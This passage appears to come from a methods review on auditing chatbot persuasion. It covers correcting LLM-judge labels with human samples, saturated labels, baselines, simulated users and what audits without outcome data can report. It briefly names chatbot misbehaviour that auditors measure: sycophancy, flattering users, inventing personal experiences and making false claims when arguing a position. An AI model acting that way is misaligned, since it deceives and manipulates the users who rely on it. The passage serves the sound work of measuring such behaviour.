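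Egami and colleagues designed their method for studies in which the label is the outcome, such as whether some groups post more hate speech, but in a test of criterion validity the label is the predictor. Researchers therefore need to correct the whole regression rather than just substitute the corrected labels, because a correction that counts 20 times adds a lot of noise, and noise in a predictor weakens the measured effect. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) comes with a worked example of errors in a predictor and demonstrates software for both methods.

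*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that just replacing the judge's labels with human ones wherever they exist can leave the estimate biased, since the judge's errors remain in all the other answers.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that having experts label 5–10% of the texts is usually enough. When a label is saturated, however, the choice of texts matters. With the judge in the table and a prevalence of 98%, a random sample of 500 answers would include only about 10 without the feature. Checking 250 answers that the judge had marked as having the feature and 250 that it hadn't would turn up about 36. Design-based supervised learning allows this uneven sampling because the researchers still know each answer's chance of being checked.

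Human labels contain mistakes too, and the judge may make some of the same ones. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels can't reveal these shared mistakes. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) simulates studies in which an LLM's yes-or-no label is the predictor, and includes a setting for how often the LLM copies the human label.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a further check. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert reviews some of their labels, mostly where they disagree. The expert also has to review some cases where they agree, because the annotators may all have chosen the same wrong label. In tests, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels. But Chew and Williams caution that the result is correct only for the label the expert would give under the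 study's rules. If those rules classify an account of how patches work as a logical appeal, the correction will not fix that mistake, however precise the estimate is.

### Alternatives to yes-or-no labels

Saturation is also a problem with human arguments. When Chen and colleagues used an LLM to label replies on r/ChangeMyView, it found an appeal to logic in about 97% of them, although half had failed to change the original poster's mind. Researchers can make such a label more informative by scoring it on a scale, comparing it with a baseline or defining it more narrowly.

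Costello and colleagues had their judge grade each strategy as absent, low, moderate or high, so two messages that both contained evidence could still get different scores. If the judge can report how confident it is in a yes-or-no label, keeping that number also helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* finds that it can noticeably affect the precision of corrected estimates. Grading lowers agreement, however, because annotators have to decide where "low" ends and "moderate" begins.

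Counting claims avoids that boundary, but whether one version used more evidence than another can depend on whether claims are counted in total or per hundred words. In *Just the Facts*, the original conversations contained more claims on average than the brief ones (26.2 versus 17.7) but fewer per hundred words (about 2.1 versus 3.0). The brief conversations reduced belief at least as much as the original ones.

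A baseline shows how much of a rate is normal. For sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the human rate from the model's. For persuasion, a plain explanation of the same facts is probably a better baseline, since subtracting its rate removes the labels that explanation alone would receive. Researchers then have to justify their choice of baseline and write or collect the texts. Subtraction also doesn't remove the judge's errors. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 7. And if nearly every baseline text already receives the label, the model's rate can't be much higher.

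A narrower label might be "gives a statistic that favours one option and leaves out the comparable figure for the others". This would exclude most explanations and tell readers much more about what the chatbot did. But the behaviour might be so rare that false alarms outnumber real cases, and the judge would need to know what the other options were. Researchers may also try many narrow labels and keep the ones that happen to predict belief change. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes an earlier method by Fong and Grimmer that avoids this problem by finding features in one set of texts and estimating their effects in another.

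### Simulated users

A study with thousands of participants is expensive, so researchers might use an LLM to simulate the readers. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested this with 391 people in the UK, who gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six LLMs then simulated each participant, using a profile of their background and personality. When the models started from people's real initial views, five of the six had no overall bias in either direction. But the models couldn't reproduce those initial views, and their simulated views changed more often than people's did and by smaller amounts. They also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

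That last failure is the most serious here, because the patches study depends on detecting which of two very similar answers is more convincing. The instructions also matter, since all eight models in Chen and colleagues' study became harder to persuade when asked to predict someone else's reaction instead of playing that person.

Better simulations may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated user that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates it after each message. The simulated user scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for LLMs with ordinary prompts. However, a simulation can change its beliefs realistically and still respond to a particular statistic differently than a person would.

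For now, simulated users are useful for finding confusing questions and broken software before real people take part. Researchers could also treat simulated reactions like a judge's labels and correct them with a random sample of human reactions. If the simulation ranks answers poorly, the study would need almost as many participants as before, but the correction would still keep the simulation from biasing the result.

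### What an audit can report without outcome data

Many audits will never include human readers, but they can still measure a good deal about the text. The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues can show how often each technique appeared under its coding scheme and how those rates changed when the models were instructed to persuade. Correcting the rates with a random human-labelled sample would make them more reliable, and reporting the rates for plain explanations of the same subjects would make them easier to interpret. An audit can also compare models if they answered the same questions and the judge is about equally accurate on each. It should also report differences in response length.

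Auditors can establish some important facts about influence without measuring anyone's reaction. They can check whether a chatbot's statistics are true, whether it invents personal experiences, and whether its recommendation changes when a different product is sponsored. They can also find that one model flatters users more often than another, or that a model makes more false claims when it argues for a position.

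An audit that doesn't test replies on readers can't measure how many people a chatbot persuaded or which techniques worked, so "share of replies with a labelled technique" is a more accurate name for its main result than "persuasion rate". If the auditors publish the replies along with the labels, other researchers can later show the replies to people and measure whether their beliefs change.
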